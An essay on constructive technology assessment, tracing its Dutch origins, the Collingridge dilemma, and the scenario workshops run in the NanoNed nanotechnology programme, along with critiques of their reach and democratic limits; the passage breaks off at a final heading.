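# Constructive Technology Assessment: from Dutch nanotechnology to AI governance

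## The Dutch idea of assessing a technology while it is being built

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is an approach in which users, regulators, campaigners and social scientists take part in developing a technology, instead of judging its effects afterwards. Arie Rip, Johan Schot and colleagues worked it out in the Netherlands from the mid-1980s, drawing on research into how technology and society shape each other. Its largest trial on an emerging technology took place in the 2000s within NanoNed, the Dutch national nanotechnology research programme. Scholars have since proposed similar methods for artificial intelligence, though few call them CTA.

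### Why assessment came too late

Constructive technology assessment grew out of technology assessment (TA), the organised study of a technology's possible effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) traces TA to the forecasts that American think tanks such as RAND wrote in the 1950s to help corporations and government agencies plan their investments. Public worry about technology's side effects grew in the same years, and analysts began to study these effects too. Joseph Coates, who wrote an early definition of TA, wanted analysts to stress consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed". In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which often drew up several policy options, each based on different values, and left the choice to the politicians. Congress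 abolished the office after Republicans won a majority in the 1994 elections.

This approach assumed that experts could predict how a technology would develop and affect society, but often they could not. Van den Ende and colleagues mention a forecaster who wrongly expected glass fibre to replace synthetic fibre in tyres. They also mention the telephone, which companies introduced for business but customers adopted for conversation. Hardly anyone foresaw the 1973 oil crisis, which made many assessments worthless, including some that nobody had thought were about energy.

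The other problem was timing, which better forecasts would not have fixed. Schot (2001) points out in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* that even the later kinds of TA that consult the public assess options engineers have already designed. By then, people are discussing how to regulate the technology, and hardly anyone is still asking what it should be.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time its bad effects are clear, it has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). One of his examples was the car, whose design was still easy to change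 in 1908, when nobody could have anticipated the air pollution it would cause.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology is hard to control late partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge also wrote of entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares the resulting development to a train running on a track. The paper also questions the dilemma's assumptions. The dilemma assumes a clear early phase and a clear late one, though Collingridge was vague about where either begins. It also assumes that useful knowledge is factual prediction, and that whoever does the controlling is outside the process, as a government that must decide when to step in.

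CTA rejects that last assumption. If developers and the people who will live with a technology steer it together during design, no outside controller has to pick a single moment to intervene. The problem of foresight remains, as Schot acknowledges. He recommends that project managers anticipate effects repeatedly throughout design and use, and keep development flexible enough to postpone or reverse choices. His example is a waste disposal site whose design allowed later changes to reduce risk, which gave the designers and social groups time to negotiate what a safe site would be. Collingridge also wanted technologies to stay controllable, though Liebert and Schmidt worry that taking his criteria seriously could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

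At an OECD workshop in Tokyo in 2000, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that nobody can predict a technology's impacts, so assessors might as well give up. Rip replied that present commitments already limit what can happen next, so assessors can anticipate some of it. He added that a forecast can be useful even if it doesn't come true, because people who heed a warning may prevent the harm. His reply seems right for dangers that somebody has thought of, but it helps less with those that nobody has foreseen.

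### Promotion and control

Rip and Schot attributed the lateness of assessment to the industrial revolution, when developing technology became a separate activity, done by engineers in firms and research institutes. The engineers had a cultural mandate to develop new technology because it counted as progress almost by definition. Other institutions dealt with the consequences. Rip and Schot called this the division of labour between promotion and control, and it survives in governments where one ministry promotes innovation and another regulates its results.

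Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes designers in laboratories as free to tinker without considering the effects of their work, on the theory that considering them would harm creativity. Regulators then limit how the resulting technology is used, but leave the research alone. Schot's main evidence that this arrangement works badly is environmental. Governments added rules from the 1980s onwards, and industry added chimney filters and catalytic converters, but many of the problems persisted because they came from the way people produced and consumed things.

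Technology assessment (TA) began as a way to help control technology, separate from the work of promoting it. TA offices informed legislators and regulators, who otherwise heard about a technology late and knew little about it. This reduced their disadvantage but didn't change how developers worked, and some developers called TA "technology harassment". The division between promotion and control also lets everyone deny responsibility for harm. In Schot's account, developers blame harmful effects on the way people use a product, while users say producers should never have been free to sell it and turn to the government for protection. CTA tries to make assessment part of promotion, so that both groups share responsibility for what they make.

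### From a policy memorandum to a research programme

The Dutch government was the first to take up these ideas. In a 1984 policy memorandum, it asked for TA that would accompany decisions continuously and help people articulate what they needed from new technologies. Two years later it founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), on the recommendation of a commission under Gerhart Rathenau. In 1987 Rip and four co-authors wrote an exploratory study for NOTA, *Constructief Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek*, in which they set out to develop the constructive approach. Another NOTA study recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 per cent of its funds on assessing impacts from the start.

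NOTA's main practical attempt was PRISMA, a project to bring cleaner technology into firms. It did well by ordinary standards. Some firms began to consider environmental effects in their designs, and ministries moved their support from treating waste to preventing it. Schot is less satisfied because the project never led to the more radical designs that would have meant talking to environmental groups and users, its checklist separated technical from social matters, and it drifted towards many small measures that were easy to adopt.

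Evaluators concluded in 1992 that NOTA should do more for Parliament and public debate. The office then turned to events such as a three-day conference in 1993, at which fifteen lay people questioned experts about transgenic animals. It became the Rathenau Institute in 1994. Within a decade of helping to launch CTA, the organisation had mostly stopped doing it, and the work continued in universities, especially at Twente, where Rip was a professor. *Managing technology in society* (Rip, Misa and Schot, 1995) collected cases from biotechnology, clean technology, information technology and medicine. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) reviewed the field and proposed three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

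### Three strategies, and the electric car

Schot and Rip wrote of "modulation", meaning adjustments to developments already under way, because they did not think anyone could direct technical change from above. They based this idea on a model adapted from evolutionary economics. Engineers produce variations, and markets, rules and habits select among them, but engineers, unlike genes, can anticipate the selection and try to influence it. An intervention can therefore change the conditions of selection, protect an unusual variation, or improve the connection between designers and those who select.

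In technology forcing, an authority sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet, so developers have to come up with something that does. The best-known case is California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, which obliged large carmakers to sell some cars without exhaust emissions. Forcing does not require a meeting, but Schot counts it as a CTA strategy because developers, regulators and social groups end up responding to one another anyway, provided that the authority designs the measure well. Firms can also respond to the rule itself. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) examines how the carmakers combined innovation with political influence from 1990 to 2013.

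Loci for alignment are places or occasions where actors who normally work apart can adjust to each other. In earlier work Schot had used the term "technological nexus" for an alliance that brings technology, market and regulation together. A car-recycling study for the Dutch assessment office, from around 1990, illustrates this. Car designers wanted new materials to make vehicles lighter, but the companies that dismantled old cars wanted materials they could recycle, and the new ones made this harder. Van den Ende and colleagues report that getting the two groups to communicate and adapting the design process contributed to a solution.

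Strategic niche management means creating a protected space, or niche, where people can use a promising technology before it can compete, then withdrawing the protection in a controlled way. The Dutch group developed the idea largely through work on electric vehicles. In *Strategies for shifting technological systems* (1994), Schot, Hoogma and Elzen compared Dutch and Californian efforts and asked what could turn the electric car from "a plaything" into a marketable product. At the time, it could not have competed with petrol cars on price and range. In an experiment, a limited group of drivers could still use it, and the organisers could learn which journeys it suited and what the drivers thought of it. Remco Hoogma, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Twente on such experiments, looked for three processes in a working niche: participants come to share more specific expectations, they learn about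 users and regulation as well as batteries, and a network forms that will support the technology when the trial ends.

The niche strategy has two official aims: to learn whether a technology is desirable and to speed up its adoption. These aims are harder to reconcile than its proponents suggest, because people who have spent years building support for electric cars are less likely than others to conclude that a town would be better off with buses.

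The niche strategy also proved slower than its proponents had hoped. In *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport*, Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues (2002) drew on sixteen case studies of European transport experiments and admitted to having been "over-optimistic" about niches as a tool for large transitions. They found that the feedback that should carry a technology out of its niche was far weaker than they had expected and took five years or more. The Dutch car market also changed slowly. According to *Making the Market*, the combustion engine remained dominant in the Netherlands from 1990 to 2008, plug-in hybrids surged from 2009 and fully electric cars only from 2016, and national policy incentives were critical to the change. The experiments can still be a useful way of learning, but this evidence suggests that a government has to alter the market as well, which brings the niche strategy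 closer to forcing than the list of three strategies implies.

### Enactors and comparative selectors

In *Technology assessment*, Garud and Ahlstrom (1997) studied how people assess health care technologies, including cochlear implants. They found that "insiders", who develop a technology, and "outsiders", who use or regulate it, assess it differently because of their different roles. Insiders think about how their project will unfold, while outsiders ask how it compares with the alternatives.

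Rip adapted the distinction for CTA, renaming the parties enactors and comparative selectors. Enactors work to realise a technology and tend to see the world as helping or hindering that project. Comparative selectors, such as buyers, regulators and campaign groups, weigh the technology against alternatives. Enactors see society as a series of barriers, so even a sincere question about side effects sounds to them like another barrier. They then repeat the promise of the technology and treat anyone still unpersuaded as an opponent of progress. In public, this tends to provoke more and sharper criticism.

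The new names matter because people can change positions, whereas "insider" and "outsider" suggest that their positions are fixed. Greenpeace is a very clear example of a comparative selector, but Greenpeace Germany once wanted an environmentally friendly refrigerator and worked with scientists and a manufacturer to get one built. During that period it was an enactor, with its own product to defend.

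The two groups sometimes meet and examine each other's situation, for example at a hearing at the US Food and Drug Administration. Garud and Ahlstrom call these occasions "bridging events". CTA practitioners try to arrange such meetings on purpose, and earlier in a technology's development than a regulator would.

### What CTA is for

CTA's founders have claimed several goals for it, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others. The most immediate goal is to broaden design by bringing more kinds of people and more considerations into the development of a technology. An observer can check whether this happened by looking at who took part and what they discussed.

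Societal learning is harder to establish. Schot separates first-order learning, in which participants get better at specifying what users and regulators want and at connecting it to the design, from second-order learning, in which they question those wants and their own assumptions. Reflexivity is the degree to which institutions take account of how technology and society shape each other. It concerns the routines of firms, ministries and research bodies, so a workshop can make its participants more thoughtful without increasing reflexivity. The broadest aim, which Schot and Rip called "a better technology in a better society", concerns results, and no single exercise could prove that it had achieved them. Schot holds that the participants work out what counts as better during the process, so the answer depends heavily on who they are.

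Schot has given conflicting accounts of how the goals relate. In 2001 he wrote that CTA embraces broadening as an end in itself. In the encyclopedia entry he denies this, arguing that a broader process is better only if it makes room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning. This more demanding view, which seems to be the later one, fits his own cases better.

One example comes from a Dutch programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993. Representatives of firms, universities, supermarkets, ministries, consumers and environmental organisations met three times to discuss protein foods that could replace meat. The discussions showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several firms and universities started new research. The meetings succeeded in broadening the design process, and Schot found plenty of first-order learning but no second-order learning.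 The participants sought consensus and never discussed the values that people attach to food.

The planning of a new harbour area at Rotterdam, which began in 1996, was almost the opposite case. Nobody had designed it as CTA, but Schot treats it as CTA in practice. The government opened a debate on whether the port needed to expand at all, and environmental and other groups argued that harbour companies were wasting the land they had, because building on new ground cost less than cleaning up polluted sites. The dispute made people re-examine their assumptions, and Schot credits the process with second-order learning and reflexivity. The government decided to build the harbour, with some added measures and further studies of its effects. Of the participants surveyed, 71 per cent said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. A critic who wants CTA to make technology more democratic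 would call that a failure. Schot regards democratic criteria as a complement to his own, and says that CTA's proponents never made democracy a prominent goal.

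## How a constructive assessment is carried out

In a CTA exercise, developers, firms, regulators and campaign groups meet in a workshop to discuss how a technology might develop. Most of the work comes before the workshop. An analyst, normally a social scientist, has to study the field, work out what constrains the people in it, write scenarios and decide whom to invite. NanoNed researchers developed this procedure over almost twenty workshops, largely by trial and error.

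### Insertion

The analyst begins by going to the places where people make choices about the technology. For nanotechnology, these included laboratories, conferences and the planning meetings where scientists and firms drew up roadmaps. Rip and Douglas Robinson, who wrote his doctoral thesis in the programme, call this long-term movement through a field "insertion". The analyst is a visitor but has to understand the science well enough to discuss it.

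A CTA analyst visits laboratories to gather data, as ethnographers have done for decades, but also to change something, if only gently. Asking who will regulate a new material may be enough. Insertion also differs from projects that embed social scientists in laboratories, such as the one Erik Fisher leads at Arizona State University. Rip and Robinson think the analyst must also visit funders, firms and policy meetings, because they shape what happens in the laboratory.

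Robinson spent years in Frontiers, a European network of institutes that developed nanotechnology instruments for the life sciences, where he went from "foreigner" to "regular". He put together an overall picture of the field and tested it in conversations with the scientists. This showed them that he knew their field, and he learned from their reactions where he was wrong.

An analyst who spends that long among developers may come to see things as they do. Rip and Robinson also found that nanoscientists and policy makers tended to give social scientists a service role, in which they helped with the developers' plans but had little freedom to question them. Rip and Robinson advise analysts to keep moving in and out of the field and to make their separate role clear to everyone, though they admit there is no simple recipe. Robinson's own case suggests how hard this is, since the scientists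 valued him partly for his help with roadmaps. The scientists had also become more welcoming mainly in response to public concern about risk and calls for responsible development, and a laboratory that admits an analyst for that reason has not necessarily agreed to change anything.

### Finding the future that is already likely

The analyst uses the findings to diagnose how people in the field depend on one another. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (Te Kulve and Rip, 2011) mentions researchers who might move in a new direction but whose funders' rules keep them on the old one. Such dependencies, together with existing commitments and expectations, make some developments much more likely than others. CTA researchers call the likely outcome the endogenous future, which is roughly what will happen if nobody does anything unusual.

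Te Kulve and Rip map what people in a field promise and fear, which rules apply to them and who works with whom. They also ask how willing firms are to coordinate with others before a product exists. Monsanto, for instance, refused to talk to civil society groups about its genetically modified products, while DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on a framework for the risks of nanomaterials. Some important parties are outside the field. In 2004 the insurer Swiss Re published a report on the risks of nanoparticles, and people began to treat a contested worry as legitimate.

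The mapping works best when people have already made some commitments but can still change course. This limits how early CTA can start, because in a very new field there are few dependencies to map.

### Why scenarios start from the present

Promoters exaggerate what a technology will do, especially when they apply for funding, so their claims are an unreliable starting point for a scenario. Funders know this and discount the claims, but ethicists have often taken them more literally.

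In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) use the term "speculative ethics" for arguments that begin with a possible technology and go on to treat it as inevitable. For example, a writer supposes that a device might one day read people's thoughts, then discusses the privacy problems that it will cause. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher, had already criticised this way of arguing in *If and Then* (2007), which discusses technologies meant to remove human physical and mental limits.

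In the case of brain implants, for example, such arguments leave out several facts. The brain adapts to an implant, and other parts of the brain may take over the functions concerned, so nobody can predict an implant's effects from the device alone. Reading thoughts would also require progress in linguistics and cognitive psychology, which move more slowly than sensor technology. Meanwhile, doctors could already use deep-brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, and it could alter patients' moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip complain that ethicists of nanotechnology mostly overlooked this.

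The editors of a book on nanoethics had defended speculation by arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that attention is limited, so time spent on remote possibilities is taken from more pressing ones. They want "reality checks" on promises before anybody builds an ethical argument on them. Their point about attention is good, but it doesn't settle how much attention to reserve for a harm that is unlikely but very large. Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation can never count as applied ethics, but sees it as exploratory philosophy, which can still examine what speculative visions mean.

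CTA scenarios contain speculation too. The writer starts from the endogenous future, imagines an intervention, and works out how others would respond. At first, the analyst judges whether each step is plausible. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that a wider group should negotiate both how plausible an imagined future is and whether anyone wants it. A workshop allows some of this negotiation, because participants can change the scenarios. It is less likely to correct the method's main weakness, which is that scenarios built from present dependencies tend to miss whatever breaks them.

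### The waiting game in food packaging

In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, Haico te Kulve studied the use of nanotechnology in food packaging and drug delivery. In packaging, researchers were working on clay composites that made plastic a better barrier, silver particles that killed microbes, and sensors that detected spoiled food. Industry observers expected nanotechnology to change a quarter of the food packaging market within a decade.

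Few firms wanted to be the first to introduce the new packaging. The materials were expensive, and firms did not know whether consumers would accept the packaging or what regulators would require. Friends of the Earth had already raised concerns about silver particles. Some promoters of nanotechnology had become so worried about public fear that Rip called their condition "nanophobia phobia". Large retail chains, which largely decided which packaging reached the market, were also unsure about consumers. Te Kulve and Rip describe a waiting game in which firms waited for clearer rules before investing in products, while regulators waited to clarify the rules until firms introduced some.

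The mapping also helped to explain why nobody had ended the waiting. Brand owners, retailers, distributors and waste managers all wanted different things from packaging, and the firms that might have cooperated were competitive and secretive. The food company Kraft had started a nanotechnology consortium in 2000 but later reduced its visible involvement. By then the industry's conferences were mostly about sustainability. If nobody intervened, the waiting would continue. Te Kulve started from this endogenous future and wrote three scenarios, which differ mainly in who tries to end the waiting.

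In the scenario "Only a little nano", nobody manages to break the impasse. In te Kulve and Rip's version, research institutes notice it but decide that ending it is not their job. Under pressure to produce useful results quickly, they drop their long-term work on packaging, and the firms seem content. In Rip and Robinson's later summary, academic and industrial researchers do try to break the deadlock by working together, but only niche products result. The big promise fades in both versions, and in te Kulve and Rip's version so does the discussion of what the technology might do to society.

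In "Regulation helps", governments act first. Politicians and campaign groups press the food agencies to assess the risks and write rules. Consumers and retailers are expected to have more confidence in regulated products, so firms can invest with less uncertainty. But the rules are a burden for small companies, which have few products to fall back on if a controversy breaks out. Big firms proceed cautiously and welcome the rules, which mostly keep out their competitors. This may surprise developers who think of regulation as a barrier.

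"Thresholds are passed" begins when a few researchers and industrialists set up joint platforms to develop nano packaging. They persuade some critical campaign groups to join by arguing that this will give them influence over the technology. The firms hope the groups' presence will make the products legitimate. Government agencies add their support, and when the results look promising, suppliers of pharmaceutical packaging join, which brings economies of scale.

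Te Kulve and Rip stress that events could combine all three scenarios, and note that the use of nanotechnology grows from the first to the third. This ordering is open to criticism. People don't examine nano packaging carefully and decide against it in any of the scenarios. The scenarios also treat the waiting game as something to break, which te Kulve and Rip concede is how promoters see it. To correct for this, they make the organiser responsible for including wider issues, such as how people will dispose of the packaging and whether they can rely on longer shelf dates. This relies heavily on an organiser whose work the promoters may be funding.

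### The workshop and what comes after

Te Kulve brought detailed versions of the scenarios to a workshop in early 2009. Organisers use the mapping to decide who should attend such a workshop. For food packaging, te Kulve and Rip list material suppliers, brand owners, research institutes, regulators, campaign groups and above all retailers, because retailers could keep a product off the shelves. Scenarios can suggest further participants. The third scenario showed that makers of pharmaceutical packaging might matter, although they were hardly visible in the industry at the time.

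The workshop should be a bridging event, so it needs both enactors and comparative selectors. With the right mix, the discussion resembles what would happen outside the workshop, except that participants can consider changing their strategy without immediate consequences. The scenarios give them something definite to argue about. Enactors will recognise the forward-looking story, but the writer adds twists they do not expect. In a workshop on organic electronics, for example, a scenario included a cycle of hype and disappointment over radio tags used for security, and participants then discussed at length whether government measures could help realise such promises. If an organisation causes trouble in a scenario, one of its members may be at the workshop and able to explain why it would.

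Participants should leave with a better idea of what the others will do and, perhaps, a different strategy. They do not produce a verdict on the technology. The exercise can fail if the scenarios seem irrelevant to participants or are so familiar that nobody learns anything. Robinson found that the less successful NanoNed workshops suffered because participants had little at stake.

A good discussion can also fail to affect what happens outside it. In France, researchers and local stakeholders worked together on the design of a field trial of genetically modified vines. Five years later, in August 2010, opponents of genetic modification destroyed the plants.

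Organisers usually follow up with interviews. Some NanoNed participants said afterwards that a workshop had let them look beyond their own interests, though some found this easier than others. At Utrecht University, van Merkerk (2008) compared the effects of different workshop designs and used follow-up interviews to record how participants had changed their scenarios. Such interviews can show that participants' thinking has changed, but not whether they will act on it. An analyst who stays in the field can watch for changes in what they do, although it is hard to tell what caused them because so many others are trying to influence the same firms and laboratories. Te Kulve also used workshops as "windows on the world", because how participants deal with one another reveals something about their industry.

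### Is it enough to invite the people with influence?

The organisers of a CTA workshop choose who attends and favour people who can affect the technology. Several critics think this leaves out too much. In *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse*, Genus (2006) argues that CTA should emphasise interaction and criticism based on democratic principles. He also wants researchers to analyse what limits the role of non-experts in practice.

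Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, bases his criticism on NanoSoc, a Flemish nanotechnology project that drew on CTA and three other approaches. Unlike most CTA workshops, it included citizens. The organisers assumed everybody would cooperate, but some participants thought the public needed scientific education more than a say. When such differences appeared, the organisers appealed for more cooperation and did not address the conflict, which allowed people to pursue their own strategies. Van Oudheusden also points out that anyone who puts economic concerns above social ones is at a disadvantage before the discussion begins. Unlike an elected government, the participants cannot enforce what they decide. NanoSoc had no tangible effect on the strategies of the two research centres involved.

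Technology assessors have long drawn on Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a rational discussion that ends in consensus. In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte argue that this approach has reached an impasse. They propose combining it with ideas from Chantal Mouffe, who argues that some conflicts are permanent and that a healthy democracy gives opponents a place to fight them out as legitimate adversaries.

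Te Kulve and Rip responded to an earlier version of van Oudheusden's criticism. They argue that some people will dominate any meeting, and that the organisers are also constrained because they have to negotiate with sponsors. They suggest that the scenarios should show who has power over whom, and should include the organisers and their agenda so that participants can question those too. This could make the discussion more honest, but it does not help people who were never invited.

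Rip and Robinson are more direct about who should take part. They consider it inappropriate to criticise CTA activities as insufficiently democratic, because CTA has other goals. They add that public engagement exercises often gather people with little or no power to act, and can end up empty as a result. An evaluation of British engagement projects on nanotechnology provides some support for this. It found that the projects improved understanding between scientists and the public but lacked clear links to policy. NanoSoc also partly fits. Its organisers concentrated on laboratory scientists, and van Oudheusden attributes its lack of impact to larger decisions being made elsewhere.

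The argument about goals is weaker. If the participants decide what counts as a better technology, the people who will live with it can reasonably object to being left out. Schot described CTA as bringing together "all interested parties", a wider group than those with the power to act.

In the food packaging case, uncertainty about consumers was one of the main causes of the waiting game, yet te Kulve and Rip's list of participants includes no consumers, only retailers and campaign groups that might speak for them. That is defensible if the purpose is to help firms and regulators rethink their plans. But in the third scenario, the firms want campaign groups to take part because their presence will make the products look legitimate. A real company could likewise use a CTA workshop as evidence that the public had agreed, though Rip and Robinson's reply would not justify this.

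## What the nanotechnology programme did and what it changed

NanoNed was a consortium of Dutch universities, the applied research organisation TNO and the electronics company Philips. It ran from 2004 to 2010 with money from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and by 2009 more than 400 researchers were working on around 200 projects. *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (van Merkerk, 2007) gives NanoNed's goals as building shared laboratory equipment, strengthening Dutch research and passing useful knowledge to industry. NanoNed also had its own technology assessment programme from 2003, although none of these goals required studying the effects of nanotechnology on society.

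### Why nanotechnologists paid for assessment

The idea for the assessment programme came from David Reinhoudt, NanoNed's acting director. In 2002 he noticed that people in the United States had begun to study the social implications of nanotechnology, and he wanted to act before he had to. He asked Rip to spend a million euros on assessment and told him a proposal of a few pages would do. Rip led the programme, which paid for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It produced eight doctoral theses, although the University of Twente funded one of them itself, and that thesis did not take its questions from CTA.

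Genetically modified crops were a recent example of what could go wrong for nanotechnology. Van Merkerk writes that their developers had dealt with the public too late, whereas nanotechnologists still had time. People in the field disagreed about what to do, and some thought it was enough to explain the science better.

NanoNed also needed to look credible. Government agencies, commentators and the programme's reviewers all attached great importance to the assessment work, which helped to justify giving the consortium public money. NanoNed therefore got part of what it was paying for as soon as the assessment programme existed, whatever the workshops went on to achieve, although this doesn't make the research insincere.

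### Lab-on-a-chip

A lab-on-a-chip is a small device that does the work of laboratory equipment by moving tiny amounts of fluid through channels. Van Merkerk's examples include a device from the company Medimate for testing patients where they receive care, and a way to analyse DNA by pulling its strands through a nanoscale channel. Researchers had many such ideas in the mid-2000s, and nobody knew which would succeed.

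Van Merkerk's assessment had three steps. He first sent participants information about the field. He then interviewed each of them and helped them build a personal scenario of how the technology might develop, using a map with four boxes for different aspects. (In te Kulve's food-packaging exercise, the analyst wrote the scenarios.) Finally, he brought the participants together in what he called "multilogue" workshops. He ran four versions, which differed in how they used the scenarios and in the mix of participants. For some versions, he analysed the scenarios beforehand and picked out issues to discuss.

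*Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* (Van Merkerk and Smits, 2008) presents this approach as a way to "bypass" the Collingridge dilemma. That claim seems too strong, because personal scenarios can show that a chemist and a hospital doctor expect different things from the same chip, but not which of them is right.

The most useful finding may come from the workshop transcripts. Van Merkerk looked at moments when participants described what another party wanted or ought to do. When nobody from that party was present, the others tended to add further descriptions of their own, whereas a representative who was present had to answer and explain their own position. This supports the CTA practice of inviting regulators and users, because developers who talk only among themselves can easily form an inaccurate picture of regulators.

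Two months later, van Merkerk interviewed the participants again and recorded where their scenarios had changed. The workshops had helped participants understand their position in relation to others, and some positions had shifted. But participants had started little that was new, which he called "limited initialised action". Two months is a short time for a company or laboratory to change its research plans, so more may have followed after the interviews.

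The comparison between the four versions can show that one design worked better than another, but not how the same people's ideas would have changed in two months without any workshop. Van Merkerk tried to address this with "attribution stories", which connect the effects he observed to what happened in the discussions. These are helpful, but participants who have just spent an afternoon with an interviewer's project may overstate its influence.

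Van Merkerk's measure of long-term success also favours adoption. The aim was to improve "societal embedment", which means that a technology finds a market, satisfies regulators and gains public acceptance. He recognises that some applications may be undesirable, but if a workshop persuaded a company to abandon one, this measure would not count that as a success.

### Drug delivery and organic electronics

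Besides food packaging, te Kulve studied drug delivery, where researchers design very small carriers to take a medicine through the body, ideally to where it is needed. *Economic and societal dimensions of nanotechnology-enabled drug delivery* reviews what people in the field thought about markets, regulation, cost-effectiveness and ethics. They often left these matters out, or mentioned them only when promising what the technology would do.

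Te Kulve chose the two fields because they contrasted. He ran CTA workshops that used scenarios, and also followed what people were doing outside the workshops, such as setting up forums and trying to establish rules. Drug delivery turned out to have a waiting game too.

Te Kulve and Rip describe a common pattern in which managers deal with their business partners first, then with regulators, and with the wider public only at the end. Te Kulve was surprised to find that people in the fields he studied considered more of the social side than he had expected from their position in the industry. This fits poorly with the theory of enactors and comparative selectors, which predicts that developers will see society mainly as a set of obstacles. The theory may still describe how they react to criticism, but they were evidently able to see society as more than that.

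Te Kulve found that only some actors tried to connect the promotion of nanotechnology with its control, while the rest left this work to them. People in both drug delivery and packaging recognised the same two ways of reducing uncertainty, developing rules and coordinating their plans. These findings are more about the two fields than about CTA. The workshops usefully helped te Kulve see how the industries worked, but they could have done this without changing anything.

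Alireza Parandian's research on organic large-area electronics led to a similar conclusion. This technology uses carbon-based materials to make circuits that can cover large surfaces. Companies in the field had heard many exaggerated promises and wanted to know which to take seriously. They appreciated the workshops because talking to the other parties reduced their uncertainty, a benefit they could get without changing their products.

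### How much the workshops changed

Rip and Robinson judged that the CTA activities had worked well, except for the workshops where participants had too little at stake. Nanoscientists had seen social scientists as intruders in 2004 but came to welcome them, and scenario workshops were becoming established in parts of the field.

This shows that scientists had accepted CTA, largely because of outside pressure, but it is weaker evidence that CTA had influenced them. Rip and Robinson argue that the field had become more reflexive, because many people in it were now trying to anticipate and coordinate. But the workshops were only one part of that change, and te Kulve found people anticipating social questions outside the workshops too.

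Rip and Robinson write that it was too early to see any better technology, and that nobody could attribute it to CTA if it did appear. Better technology, CTA's broadest goal, therefore can't be used to argue for or against the money spent on CTA.

An easier test would be whether a company dropped a project, a laboratory changed its plans or a regulator issued guidance sooner, and whether those responsible gave a workshop as a reason. There is little evidence of such changes. Van Merkerk reports limited action, and Rip and Robinson name no product that turned out differently because of a NanoNed workshop. There is more evidence of learning, including changed scenarios, interviews in which participants said they had looked beyond their own interests, and transcripts in which they had to answer one another.

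Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who did the work. Van Merkerk designed, ran and evaluated his own workshops. Rip supervised both him and te Kulve, led the assessment programme and co-wrote the retrospective. They knew the cases better than any outsider could, but they had reasons to hope that the method worked, so their less flattering findings, such as the limited action, are the easiest to trust.

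### The vines at Colmar

Even when a group agrees on a decision and carries it out, people outside the agreement can undo it. The clearest example is the French trial of genetically modified vines that opponents destroyed in 2010, although it did not involve nanotechnology and was not part of NanoNed. The agricultural research institute INRA ran the trial at its Colmar site after an exercise in interactive technology assessment, a method closely related to CTA that Rip studied with two colleagues.

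This exercise affected a real decision because its participants helped design the trial. The NanoNed workshops are not known to have had that kind of effect. There was also a local monitoring committee, whose members later helped write an account of the experience.

But most people who help design a field trial have already accepted that there will be one. Someone who thinks that no modified vine should grow outdoors has little reason to feel bound by what they agree, however fair the discussion was. The same could happen with nano packaging if a few campaign groups negotiated terms with the industry and others rejected the product altogether.

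### Decisions further down the chain

Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009) consider technology assessment and public engagement very valuable, but argue in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* that these can't steer innovation unless governments also pay attention to how industry works and to policies closer to the consumer.

They start from the fact that companies mostly sell nanomaterials to other companies. A university spin-off and a chemical corporation might develop titanium dioxide particles together and sell them to manufacturers of self-cleaning tiles or glass. Builders buy the tiles, estate agents sell the buildings to households, and eventually somebody drills into a wall. At each stage, people can find a new use for the material or make a commitment that is hard to reverse. A meeting organised around the original laboratory would leave out most of these stages.

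The uses of a technology also change as research proceeds. Saif Haque, a researcher at Imperial College London, was studying nanostructured materials to develop solar cells. What he learned about titanium dioxide led him to work on chemical sensors, which airports could use for security checks, and on light-emitting displays. Participants in a workshop on the social effects of his solar cells would have had no particular reason to discuss airport security.

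The problem is less serious for technologies with a clear function and few companies. Rafols and colleagues give fuel cells and lab-on-a-chip devices for analysing cells as examples. Van Merkerk's case was therefore comparatively favourable for CTA, and its results may not carry over to materials that can be used in almost any product.

Rafols and colleagues also distinguish acting early, before commitments become hard to undo, from acting upstream, near the research laboratory and far from the final customer. People often confuse the two, but a government can act early and downstream at once. To encourage solar technology, for instance, it could buy solar-powered street lighting, require renewable energy in some new housing or give households a tax incentive. These measures would influence which nanomaterials companies develop without anyone choosing a material. British policy at the time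 promoted nanomaterials through research grants, shared facilities and support for collaboration between universities and industry, and the researchers found no promotional policy aimed further downstream.

Rip and Robinson admit that CTA has an "upstream bias", but call it unavoidable for anyone who wants to deal with new technologies. The distinction between early and upstream suggests that it is only partly unavoidable, because CTA organisers can invite retailers and buyers while a technology is still young, as te Kulve and Rip recommended for food packaging. A workshop might give officials a better idea of what to require of street lights, but they would still need a budget and the authority to buy them.

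The case for downstream policy is mostly a proposal. Rafols and colleagues explain convincingly why control from the laboratory is likely to fail, but they give no example of a procurement or housing rule that redirected a nanomaterial.

### What NanoNextNL kept and changed

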